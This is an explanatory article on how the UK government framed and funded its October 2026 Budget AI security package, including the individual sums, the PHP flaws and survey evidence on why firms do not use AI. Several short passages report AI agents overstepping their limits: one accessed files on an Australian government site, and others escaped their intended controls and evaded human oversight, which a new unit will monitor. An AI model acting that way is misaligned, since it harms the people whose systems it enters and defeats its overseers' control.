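# How the UK government presented its AI security spending in the October 2026 Budget

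## What did the Chancellor announce in October 2026, and why then?

In October 2026 the UK government announced a spending programme for artificial intelligence, most of it for security: defending computer networks, watching for biological threats and testing advanced AI models. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, published a first list on 24 October, worth more than £600 million, with about two thirds going to security. Four days later the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, included a longer list in his first Budget. Press reports put the total for the longer list at more than £700 million.

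Ministers chose to present the money as national security spending, as economic policy and as a promise to workers. This choice is an example of framing, which means the purpose, order and wording a government gives a policy, as distinct from what the policy pays for.

### Budgets, and why parts of them come out early

A UK Budget is the Chancellor's statement to the House of Commons on tax, spending and borrowing, normally made once a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent official forecaster, publishes its economic and public finance forecasts on the same day, and Parliament then passes the tax changes into law. Government departments, however, get most of their money through a separate Spending Review, which fixes their budgets for several years at a time. The next review was due in 2027, so the October 2026 Budget could add to departments' plans or rearrange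 them, but not set new ones.

The Treasury released the October package, under the title *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), at six o'clock on a Saturday morning. Chancellors used to keep the whole Budget secret until they stood up to speak, and Hugh Dalton resigned in 1947 because he had told a journalist some of his tax changes on the way into the chamber. Modern governments routinely announce selected parts in the days beforehand, which is known as trailing. Speakers of the Commons routinely complain about this, since ministers are supposed to bring important news to Parliament first. On Budget day, taxes and forecasts take up most of the coverage, and a few hundred million pounds for AI might get a line or two. If the government announces the same item separately, it can get its own headlines, in words the minister picked.

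### The ministers and the public bodies

Healey had been Chancellor for exactly 100 days when he gave his Budget speech. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and Andy Burnham, the new Labour leader, replaced him and named a cabinet the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Healey first. Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026) reports that British media had not expected the appointment of Healey, who had earlier resigned as defence secretary after disagreements over the Starmer government's defence spending plans. Given that history, it is not very surprising that his AI package was weighted towards security.

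The minister in charge of AI policy is Kanishka Narayan, Labour MP for Vale of Glamorgan. He is a minister of state, a rank below the secretaries of state who make up most of the cabinet, but Burnham gave him a seat at the cabinet table. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan cited that seat as evidence that the government takes AI seriously. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, also put his name to the October package. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister.

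The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, but its most valuable asset is probably its access to some of the most powerful models before companies release them. Ministers evidently do not take that access for granted. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, Narayan described several weeks of work with AI companies and the US government "to retain" it. This work included a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

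The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber threats and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It publishes security advice, warns organisations about urgent flaws and helps them respond to serious attacks. AISI studies what AI models can do, while the NCSC works on the safety of networks and the organisations that run them. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, can cause problems in both areas, so both bodies appear in the government's plans for such incidents.

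### 12 October: the defence measures

Narayan gave his speech at Base One, Imperial's incubator for science and technology companies. He began with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect the children who worked in them, he said, but the laws achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate of four people to enforce them. His point was that a government facing a new technology needs institutions with expertise as well as legislation. (It is a convenient history for a minister about to ask for money for institutions, though not a wrong one.)

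The press picked up a blunter passage, in which Narayan warned that UK cyber defences were likely to be breached. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) led with the warning. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026), in Imperial's student newspaper, put the new measures first, but quoted Narayan calling a breach "likely, if not inevitable". It also mentioned a June incident in which an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had accessed files on an Australian government site. Narayan told the developers of such systems, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

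The most concrete of the measures announced with the speech was an extension of what the government calls frontier AI hardening, which means using the most capable AI models to find weak points in government systems so that staff can repair them. The Government Cyber Unit had already run two pilots. Narayan told Parliament that together they had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) in 18 departments, or about two and a half per repository. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), rounded this to "over 1,000" and at one point called them "potential" vulnerabilities. That qualification matters because Narayan gave Parliament no breakdown by severity. The figure is therefore good evidence that AI finds many faults in government code, but weak evidence of how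 many an attacker could have used.

The government also said it would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then going through the House of Lords. The Bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Resilience, a word ministers used all month, is the ability of infrastructure, services and firms to withstand attacks or failures and recover from them. The possible changes included a way to identify and report near misses, steps to reduce AI-driven risks that span several organisations, and better protection against loss of control, where an autonomous AI system evades human oversight.

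Planning for incidents involving AI agents was at an even earlier stage. The Cabinet Office worried that a major incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to, and would need expertise they do not yet have. Officials were working with the NCSC and AISI on who should do what, and on how to establish what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. Narayan also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification, which means checking whether a company's claims about how it built and runs an AI system are true.

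Sixteen days before the Budget, most of these measures were only intentions. Narayan used the verbs "consider", "explore" and "developing" in his written statement, and he attached no sum of money to any of the measures. He called them "first steps".

All three arguments that ministers later made for the spending had already appeared briefly on 12 October. The Cabinet Office wrote that hardening would support "longer-term adoption across the public sector". Narayan made a promise to working people in his speech, and in his statement to Parliament he presented British hardware as an answer to a security problem.

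### 21 October: the PHP flaws

The speech's warnings looked less theoretical nine days later, on Wednesday 21 October, when the developers of PHP released urgent fixes for flaws that had been in its code for more than a decade. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, where it assembles a page's content and sends it to the visitor's browser. Volunteers maintain it, and anyone may use it free of charge. It runs roughly three quarters of the websites whose programming language can be identified, according to figures in AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

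According to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026), an attacker could use the two flaws to make a server run out of memory in a way that corrupted the memory's contents, and under some conditions could then run their own code on the machine. Two security companies independently found the problem using AI. Calif found it on 1 August with the help of a large language model and spent the following weeks working on a fix. Wiz, which belongs to Google's parent company, used its own AI research tool together with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Narayan had said AISI was evaluating. Wiz wrote that the manual work would have been hard to do before AI and harder still to scale.

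The companies followed normal practice and kept the flaws secret while the PHP team prepared a fix, but the flaws did not stay completely secret. On 17 October, four days before the announcement, Amazon's security team saw someone try to exploit them on a decoy server it keeps to detect such attacks. Publishing the fix then made every site that had not yet updated an easier target within hours, because anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, and AI tools can now do this easily. AsiaOne quoted one security researcher on a "race to exploit".

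The NCSC had told British organisations to prepare for the fix before its release. Its alert, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, gave the expected hour of release and advised anyone who could not update immediately to consider taking systems offline. Many public bodies across Europe took systems offline. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) named the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own site. Xinhua reported that Oxford City Council's website was unavailable as a precaution.

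The episode supported the government's claim that AI had changed the speed and scale at which people find and exploit weaknesses. But the faulty code was in free software that much of the web depends on, not in the government's own code, so a programme that scans departments' own repositories would probably not have caught it.

### 24 October: the Treasury's statement

The October package came three days after the PHP incident, but it is unlikely to have been a response. It included new institutions and the backing of four AI companies, which would have been hard to arrange between a Wednesday and a Saturday. One item was relevant to the incident, a new centre that would use AI to find security weaknesses across the economy, but the Budget calendar explains the timing better. Narayan had set out plans without money on 12 October, and the Budget was the next major opportunity to fund them.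 Because of the PHP incident, the public had just read about government websites going offline when the package was announced.

Ministers made three claims for the spending, concerning the use of AI, workers and self-reliance. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. Money for security would therefore, in its view, also encourage businesses and public services to use AI in their ordinary work. Healey said he shared workers' concerns and promised a "distinctively British approach" that would not leave them behind. Narayan said the country must not depend entirely on technology built overseas, and the Treasury presented its support for British chips and AI companies as a way to reduce that dependence.

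### 28 October: the Budget

Healey delivered the Budget in poor economic conditions. War in the Middle East had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. He told the Commons in his *Budget 2026 speech* (2026) that oil had risen from around $70 a barrel to well over $100 and gas prices had nearly tripled since February. Inflation, which had been due to fall to its 2% target, had risen instead. The war had also made government borrowing more expensive across the G7 economies. Healey said that the UK would spend £14 billion more on debt interest "this year". HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives £14 billion as the average annual increase compared with the spring forecast, which makes the total much larger than a one-year rise would be. One year's extra interest would be about twenty times the cost of the whole Budget AI package.

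Healey ruled out cuts to public services and broad-based tax rises. Instead, he drew on headroom, the margin by which a government is forecast to meet its own fiscal rules. His tightest rule requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending. After the Budget, he expected to meet it with £15 billion to spare in 2029-30 and £22 billion in 2030-31. This left limited room for new spending, so each new item needed a justification.

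The government's slogan for the Budget, on its *Budget 2026* (2026) web page, was "Breathing space for today, fresh hope for the future". "Breathing space" meant help with the cost of living. The Treasury's press release, *Budget 2026: Breathing space for today, hope for the future* (2026), listed a £100 energy payment for up to 20 million households in England, a six-month extension of the fuel duty cut, and a 3.9% rise in the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for most adult workers.

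AI security spending does not lower energy bills, so it had to fall under the other half of the slogan. Healey had listed national security among the big challenges the Budget would tackle, and had promised to back business and "unleash innovation and growth in every postcode". Four days earlier, the Treasury had opened its AI statement with a similar promise to "unlock the opportunities of AI in every postcode". By Budget day, the package had grown to include a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls.

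## Where does the money go, and how did £600m become more than £700m?

On 24 October the Treasury put a fixed sum on ten items, and these add up to £621 million. It did not publish that total. In its statement HM Treasury promised only "hundreds of millions in investment", and readers got a more exact figure from the press. Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, wrote of "more than £600m" in the London business paper City AM. (City AM had the article ready on Friday afternoon, before the Treasury's statement came out, so the figure may well have come from a Treasury briefing.)

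On Budget day Healey added £40 million for a unit to deal with AI systems that act outside their controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. That takes the total to £685 million, slightly less than the "more than £700m" the press then reported.

The security sums of 24 October in the table below come from HM Treasury. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists the other fixed sums from that day, and Koopman's *Budget 2026: Healey bets £700m on AI to boost British tech firms* (2026) gives the two additions. The dates refer to the funding, since some of the programmes are older.

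| Item | Sum | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A laboratory using AI to detect biological threats (£100m); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) | 24 October |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI models, research, technical standards | 24 October |
| NERV Centre | £70m | AI tools to find security weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | 24 October |
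| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund | 24 October |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in UK AI companies | 24 October |
| R&D procurement scheme | £60m | Public purchases of AI research and development | 24 October |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Work with mayoral authorities | 24 October |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Research on AI, productivity and jobs | 24 October |
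| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Chip design skills | 24 October |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | A prize competition, initially on health | 24 October |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems outside their intended controls | 28 October |
| Public-sector cyber security | £24m | Hospitals, schools, local authorities and other services | 28 October |
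| **Total of the fixed sums** | **£685m** | | |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | Understanding how AI will change work (not in the total) | 24 October |

### How much of it is for security?

The four security items of 24 October total £415 million, or 67% of the £621 million. The two Budget-day items are also for security, and bring the security total to £479 million and its share to 70%. *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026), a round-up of industry reactions, quotes the head of one AI company welcoming "half a billion pounds" for AI safety and security, which fits the £479 million total.

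Including the £10 million a year for research on jobs changes these shares only slightly. Adding three years of it to the October package lowers the security share from 67% to 64%, so "about two thirds" is fair either way.

Not all of the security money is clearly for AI. HM Treasury did not mention AI when it described the £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures, and the £24 million for hospitals, schools and councils may go on ordinary protections. The £25 million challenge fund inside the National Cyber Shield is for British AI and cyber security firms, so it could equally count as industrial policy. On a strict count that excludes all three, AI security gets £365 million, which is still 53% of the Budget AI package's listed items.

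### The missing £15 million

Between the Saturday and the Wednesday, the headline figure rose by £100 million, while the listed items rose by £64 million. Some of the difference is due to rounding. The listed items first totalled £621 million, which became "more than £600m", and then £685 million, which is £700 million to the nearest hundred million. Rounding therefore explains the £700 million total that Chapman (2026) gave in *UK Budget 2026*. But Koopman wrote "more than £700m", which would require at least another £15 million beyond the listed items.

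One possible source of the difference is the £10 million a year for research on jobs. Two years of it would bring the total to £705 million, and three years to £715 million. Both totals assume that this money is separate from the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies much the same subject. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how the two sums relate. The institute's money works out at a little under £8 million a year, so the £10 million a year could already include it. If it does, three years would add only £7 million, and the total would be £692 million, still short of £700 million.

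The gap could also come from an item without a published price, such as the AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, which was part of the October package and which the NCSC will run. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the biosecurity laboratory almost certainly does not explain the gap. The two companies promised up to £200 million, and adding that to the October package would have produced a headline figure of more than £800 million four days before the Budget.

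Koopman's Budget-day article has no breakdown that adds up to £700 million, so any explanation of that figure is a guess. The £10 million a year seems the most likely explanation, but £685 million is the safer figure to use.

### Biological threats: £165 million

The security money is split almost evenly between defending against biological threats (£165 million), AI systems themselves (£160 million, for the AI Security Institute and the National Agentic Security Unit) and cyber attacks (£154 million). Cyber defence gets slightly less than the other two, which may surprise anyone who followed the PHP flaws and the warnings about breaches.

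The largest part of the biosecurity money is £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI for the detection and surveillance of biological threats. Surveillance here means testing samples, for example from patients or sewage, for early signs of an outbreak. One common method is to read all the genetic material in a sample. Most of it is harmless, and the hard part is picking out the few fragments that are dangerous or previously unknown. AI models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, so the idea is reasonable, but HM Treasury did not name the lab's methods or give an opening date when describing it.

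The other £65 million will pay for stronger surveillance and for the development of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, against priority pathogens. Koopman wrote in an article of 24 October that the lab would develop countermeasures, whereas HM Treasury listed that work under this second sum. The lab may help with work funded by both sums.

According to EconoTimes, the Cabinet Office said the lab would be an independent nonprofit. The government will put up £100 million for a body it does not run. Independence could make it easier to hire scientists who would not work for civil service pay. It also puts some distance between the lab and Parliament, which matters more here than for most research bodies because knowing how to recognise a dangerous pathogen overlaps with knowing how to make one.

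The companies' support comes on top of the public money. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI would give £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical help. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, will be research partners. Going by the stated value of their support, the two American companies could contribute twice as much to the lab as the British state, though none of it in cash.

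### AI systems themselves: £160 million

The AI Security Institute will spend its additional £120 million on testing new models, on research and on technical standards. A standard could be, for example, an agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone carry out a cyber attack, so that two laboratories testing the same model get results they can compare. The money can pay for staff and computing power, but early access to unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation.

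The National Agentic Security Unit will look for AI systems already operating outside their intended controls and respond to them, whereas the institute mostly examines models under test conditions. Koopman reported that the unit would develop ways to monitor "rogue" AI agents and handle incidents. Ministers presumably have in mind incidents like the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia in June.

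On 12 October the Cabinet Office was still planning for such incidents, and sixteen days later Healey had a new unit and a budget for it. Either the planning was further along than ministers had disclosed, or the government funded the unit before it had a plan.

An agent that breaks into a network will be difficult to detect because it can look much like a human intruder or ordinary software. The best evidence is likely to lie with the company that operates the agent, the cloud provider whose computers it runs on, and the organisation it has entered, so the unit will need all of them to share what they know quickly. Its work will also depend heavily on whether it has the legal power to demand records or order a company to shut an agent down. The £40 million can pay for analysts and monitoring tools, but any new legal powers would have to come from Parliament.

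### Cyber attacks: £154 million

The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre, will use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. "Exposure" usually refers to the parts of an organisation's systems that outsiders can reach through the internet. A scanner can often detect from outside which software a server runs and whether it is out of date. In the week of the PHP fixes, such a scan could have shown which British websites had not yet updated. The centre would need a company's permission to search its private code for unknown flaws. HM Treasury's short description is broad enough to cover both kinds of work but doesn't specify either.

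There is some evidence that such tools find vulnerabilities. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported that Narayan had told the BBC about 500 previously unknown flaws that AI had found in parts of the public sector. That may be compatible with the 1,352 vulnerabilities he had reported to Parliament, since many vulnerabilities in any organisation are known flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In that case, much of the benefit would come from fixing known flaws. HM Treasury said the NERV Centre's task is to "identify" vulnerabilities, and others will have to fix them.

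The National Cyber Shield is broader in scope. When the government gave details in July, *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) described a custom system of AI agents that would find vulnerabilities in old systems and coordinate repairs at national level. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology will develop it. SecurityWeek described "red" teams of agents, which would attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, and "blue" teams, which would defend them. The agents would also work across organisations to repair weaknesses automatically and contain breaches.

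This overlaps with the NERV Centre, since both are supposed to find vulnerabilities, and HM Treasury did not explain in its two entries how they will divide the work. Of the Shield's £60 million, £25 million goes to the challenge fund for British firms, leaving £35 million for everything else. That includes early work on a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. So far, the government has promised only to work out what the sandbox would involve.

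Stan pointed out that the Treasury had not said when it would deploy the cyber tools, or how far they would act without human oversight. The second omission is more serious, because an agent that wrongly reports a flaw wastes an hour of an analyst's time, but if it installs a bad repair on a hospital's booking system, or cuts off a server because it has mistaken normal traffic for an attack, patients may miss treatment. But requiring a person to approve every step would lose much of the speed that justifies using agents at all, and the PHP flaws had just shown how little time defenders may have. A sensible design would probably let agents search freely and restrict what they may change, but ministers had not committed to that or any other design when they announced the money.

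The £24 million for public services is small for the number of organisations it has to cover. England alone has more than 20,000 state schools, so the money would come to less than £1,200 a school even if hospitals and councils got nothing. It could pay for shared services or for help to the weakest organisations, but not for a general upgrade. Koopman also reported that ministers would consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and on how to tackle insecure technology at source. The consultation could matter more than the £24 million, because suppliers have a reason to write better software if they must pay for the damage caused by its faults.

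The Manchester centre will train government cyber and AI specialists, according to Stan. The programmes above will compete for such specialists with each other and with private companies that pay more.

### Over how many years?

Totals like £621 million and £685 million are hard to interpret without knowing how many years they cover. Spread over three years, £685 million is about £228 million a year, and over five it is £137 million. The same applies to each item. For example, the AI Security Institute's £120 million would be £40 million a year over three years or £24 million a year over five.

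HM Treasury gave no period for any of the four security items when it listed them on 24 October. The AI Economics Institute's £23 million covers three years, and the research on jobs has an annual figure with no end date. Adding these sums together, as the press did and the table above does, gives a rough measure of what the government has promised, but not of what departments will spend in a given year.

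On Budget day HM Treasury wrote that all policy in the Budget was "fully funded over the forecast". The forecast is the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), which runs to 2031-32 and covers government policies up to and including the Budget. "Fully funded" means that the government has found room for its plans within its overall tax, spending and borrowing, not that each programme brings extra money. The Treasury can raise a department's budget, pay from a central reserve, bring forward spending planned for later, or tell the department to cut something else. All four are compatible with "fully funded", but only the first two increase what the department can spend over the whole period. EconoTimes noted on 24 October that the government had not identified any savings or other changes to cover the cost.

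The 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets only up to March 2029. If part of the package runs beyond that date, the government will have to find the money for it again in the 2027 review.

### How much of it is new?

HM Treasury called the biosecurity initiative and the NERV Centre "new", and the money for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund "additional". It used neither word for the £60 million going into the National Cyber Shield. Going by these descriptions, £235 million of the October security money is for new programmes and £180 million is for programmes the government had already announced. But the government can fund a new organisation from an existing budget or give new money to an existing organisation, so these descriptions don't establish how much of the money is new.

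Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the AI Security Institute would receive £240 million. If the additional £120 million covers the same years, the institute's budget has grown by half, which is probably the clearest expansion in the package.

The government launched the Cyber Shield in April, six months before the Budget. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* covered the launch, when Dan Jarvis said the government was "laying the groundwork" for it. That month the UK government (2026) also promised £90 million over three years, through existing schemes, for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. A minister told the UK Parliament that there was more than £210 million for the Government Cyber Action Plan, a separate plan for the public sector. The Budget's £24 million is about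 a ninth of that.

Repetition is easier to see on the economic side. Civil Service World listed up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit among the plans of June 2025. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall again cited £500 million for the unit in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*. AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reports that Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced a £500 million fund alongside the AI Economics Institute in March 2026. These were very probably the same £500 million, though someone adding up the headlines would have reached £1.5 billion. October's £60 million is a 12% increase on the £500 million.

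It is also unclear whether the £60 million for research procurement is new support for companies. An earlier government press release, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, presented that competition as the latest part of Sovereign AI's support for start-ups. The October scheme is also part of Sovereign AI and uses public contracts to support British AI companies. It could be new support, either as an extension of the competition or as a separate scheme, or it could just cover part of the competition's cost.

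## Does security spending help AI adoption, as the Treasury argued?

The Treasury argued that its security spending would lead businesses and public services to use more AI, and that the economy would grow faster as a result. British surveys give this argument limited support. Firms most often say they don't use AI because they see no need for it or lack the skills, and a national cyber defence programme changes neither. The argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because a serious attack could make organisations give up AI tools.

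### The argument, step by step

HM Treasury made the argument in two sentences at the top of its list of security items on 24 October. It wrote that Britain would see the economic benefits of AI only if its essential systems, public bodies and companies were "resilient" to cyber attacks, biological threats and the new dangers that AI makes possible. It added that the package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and would "help drive adoption" by firms and the public sector, and so "unlock growth".

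Public money first makes services, infrastructure and firms harder to disrupt, so investors and founders become more willing to set up in Britain. Businesses and public services then use more AI in their ordinary work, and growth follows.

The Treasury could be right that AI will not benefit a country whose hospitals and power grid keep failing, but its conclusion that more security produces more adoption would not follow. Security may be necessary for adoption without causing it, just as a shop needs a lock to trade safely but does not attract customers by fitting a better one.

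The link between investors' confidence and adoption by users is also weak. "Confidence to build here" matters to someone deciding whether to found an AI company in Manchester or San Francisco, but a solicitor's office in Leeds can subscribe to an American model whether or not anyone builds AI in Britain. The Treasury gave no estimate of how much extra adoption it expected, which will make the claim hard to check later.

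On Budget day Healey gave a different reason for the spending. Koopman reported that he told MPs "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI" and pledged an approach built on security and sovereignty. This is a stronger case for public money, because no company can buy disease surveillance for itself alone, and when a company neglects its network, part of the harm falls on its customers and suppliers. But this case doesn't depend on more firms adopting AI.

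In the executive summary of the Budget document, HM Treasury used "resilience" more loosely. It said work on the country's big challenges, from energy bills and social housing to national security, would "build Britain's resilience to make the country more secure and better off". A few lines later, it used "signs of resilience" to mean that growth and investment had held up, as Healey did in his speech. These kinds of resilience mostly don't rise together, though the shared word could easily make a reader think they do. For example, scanning hospital networks for flaws does nothing to help the economy absorb an oil shock.

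### Confidence in what?

The usual argument that security leads to adoption is that people trust a technology, and so use it, when they see that it is safe. The Treasury did not use the word "trust" in either of its two sentences. It wrote about the "confidence" of investors and innovators, and did not mention patients, customers or staff.

Narayan had come closer to an argument about trust in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. He wrote that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". This is confidence in AI, which a firm or a patient could have or lack. He later mentioned trust itself in his speech of 12 October, when he said Britain could play its part in international work on AI "by virtue of the foundations of our trust", but he seems to have meant Britain's standing with other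 countries.

The September statement also tied security to the use of AI more loosely than the October package did. Narayan promised that as the UK invested in the capacity to use powerful AI, it would invest "in parallel" in the capacity to understand and control it, which does not imply that one depends on the other. By 24 October the Treasury was presenting security as a precondition of the economic gains.

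Some of the security work also predates the economic argument for it. Narayan told Parliament in September that the government's Defence Investment Plan had committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Less than seven weeks later, in October, the Treasury announced funding for both subjects under new names and with new sums, and included biosecurity in its case for AI adoption. It is unclear whether the Treasury was adding to the £115 million or announcing part of it again.

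Business writers use the word "trust" more readily. The British Chambers of Commerce's *BCC AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), a collection of 29 essays published in November with a foreword by Narayan, has a part called "How to scale with trust and resilience". It includes "Why trust comes before tech", by Kate Hayward of the accounting software company Xero, and a chapter by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer.

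### What changed after the November 2025 Budget

A year earlier, the government had presented its AI spending almost entirely as a way to promote growth. The trade association techUK summarised the main package, announced a few days before that year's Budget, in *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"* (2025). The headline item was an AI Growth Zone in South Wales, an area set aside for data centres and related investment, which ministers expected to bring £10 billion and 5,000 jobs over a decade. The package also included £100 million to buy AI hardware from British start-ups, up to £250 million for free computing power and up to £127 million for using AI in science. None of the five points techUK highlighted concerned security.

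The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took the same position the day after the Budget, in *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain* (2025). DSIT supported adoption directly by extending its BridgeAI programme to more sectors and appointing "AI champions" to promote the technology in particular industries. BridgeAI gives firms advice, funding and contact with AI experts, and had already supported more than 3,000 businesses in farming, construction, transport and the creative industries. DSIT presented cyber security as something British researchers might invent.

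In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then still Chancellor, listed what she thought was holding AI adoption back: access to good data, uncertainty about regulation, and the difficulty of turning inventions into commercial products (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). "Businesses need confidence to invest and deploy AI at scale", she said, and she called the right regulatory environment "a necessary condition for growth". She mentioned cyber security near the end, reminding businesses that every one of them must play its part.

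The Treasury's argument in October was therefore much like Reeves's in June. Both Reeves and the Treasury argued that confidence leads to investment and adoption, and adoption to growth, but that the government must first provide something that was missing, which was clear regulation in June and resilience in October. Much else stayed the same, including the Sovereign AI money, the support for British chips and the promise of benefits for every region.

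There were good reasons to worry more about security by October. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported AI agents doing things their operators had not intended, and the PHP flaws had just taken government websites offline across Europe. But these events are evidence about threats rather than about what stops firms from using AI. The main surveys on that question date from before the summer, so the surveys cannot have prompted the change.

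### Why firms do not use AI

Two official surveys and one smaller study show where security and trust rank. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone in early 2025 and interviewed 100 of them at greater length. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms about AI in its regular survey of business conditions, most recently in June 2026. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports on a 2026 survey of very small and small firms.

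| Survey | Firms covered | Share using AI | Main barriers | Trust and related worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | 3,500 with at least 5 staff | 16% | No identified need; limited skills | Most firms said doubts about trust did not stop or delay them |
| ONS, June 2026 | Those with 10 or more staff | 35% | Lack of expertise; cost | Employee concerns and regulation came lower |
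| SME Web, 2026 | 1,320 micro and small | 21% regularly | Cost, skills and trust | Trust was one of the three main barriers |

The shares are not directly comparable, because the surveys covered firms of different sizes and asked different questions. The findings on barriers are more consistent. Skills appear as a barrier in all three surveys, cost is prominent in two, and trust is among the leading barriers only in the survey of small firms.

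The most awkward result for the Treasury is that just over half of the firms in the DSIT survey did not see AI as relevant to them. 80% neither used it nor planned to, and in construction, hotels and transport the share was closer to 90%. Making AI more secure will not help the owner of a roofing company think of a use for it, though seeing another roofer save money with it might.

ONS figures also show that adoption was rising fast before the October package. Among firms with ten or more staff, the share using at least one AI technology rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. In June, 41% reported no barriers to adoption. Lack of expertise had delayed adoption at about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff, and cost affected 7% to 14% of firms, depending on size.

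Depth of use remains low. Only 10% of the firms using AI told the ONS they used it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. City AM's *Reeves is betting big on AI, but does the public back her?* noted that the big productivity forecasts depend on firms "totally redesigning how they operate". Several chapter titles in the British Chambers of Commerce collection make a similar point, including "The real AI challenge is not technology. It is change", by Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer.

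Some evidence supports the Treasury's argument. DSIT asked firms which barriers they faced and how significant each one was. Ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80% of the firms that had them rating them as significant, compared with 76% for high costs and 72% for unclear regulation. This suggests that a smaller group of firms has serious doubts, but it is not obvious that security spending would reassure them. When interviewers asked about the wider risks of AI, firms talked about losing human contact, job losses and relying on the technology too much.

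In the interviews, firms also discussed the safety of their own AI systems, and they usually worried about data security and inaccurate outputs. Firms that did not use AI trusted it less, often because they had little idea how it would work in their business. Training would probably reduce these firms' distrust more than a new cyber centre would.

The DSIT survey is also old for such a fast-changing technology. In early 2025 only 7% of the firms using AI used agents, and firms were more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with tools that write and process text (18%). An agent that can send payments or change files does more damage when something goes wrong than a chatbot that drafts a letter. As more firms try agents, security could well rank higher among the barriers to adoption, and a new survey might give the Treasury's argument more support.

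Other bodies that have studied the question point mostly to skills and money. After the November 2025 Budget, the CBI, a British employers' group, said that small and medium-sized firms faced skills shortages, infrastructure gaps and financial constraints. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, the International Monetary Fund said the gains depend on infrastructure, finance for innovation, regulation, skills and openness to trade. Its summary also recommended work on supply-chain resilience, which is about as close as the summary came to the Treasury's argument.

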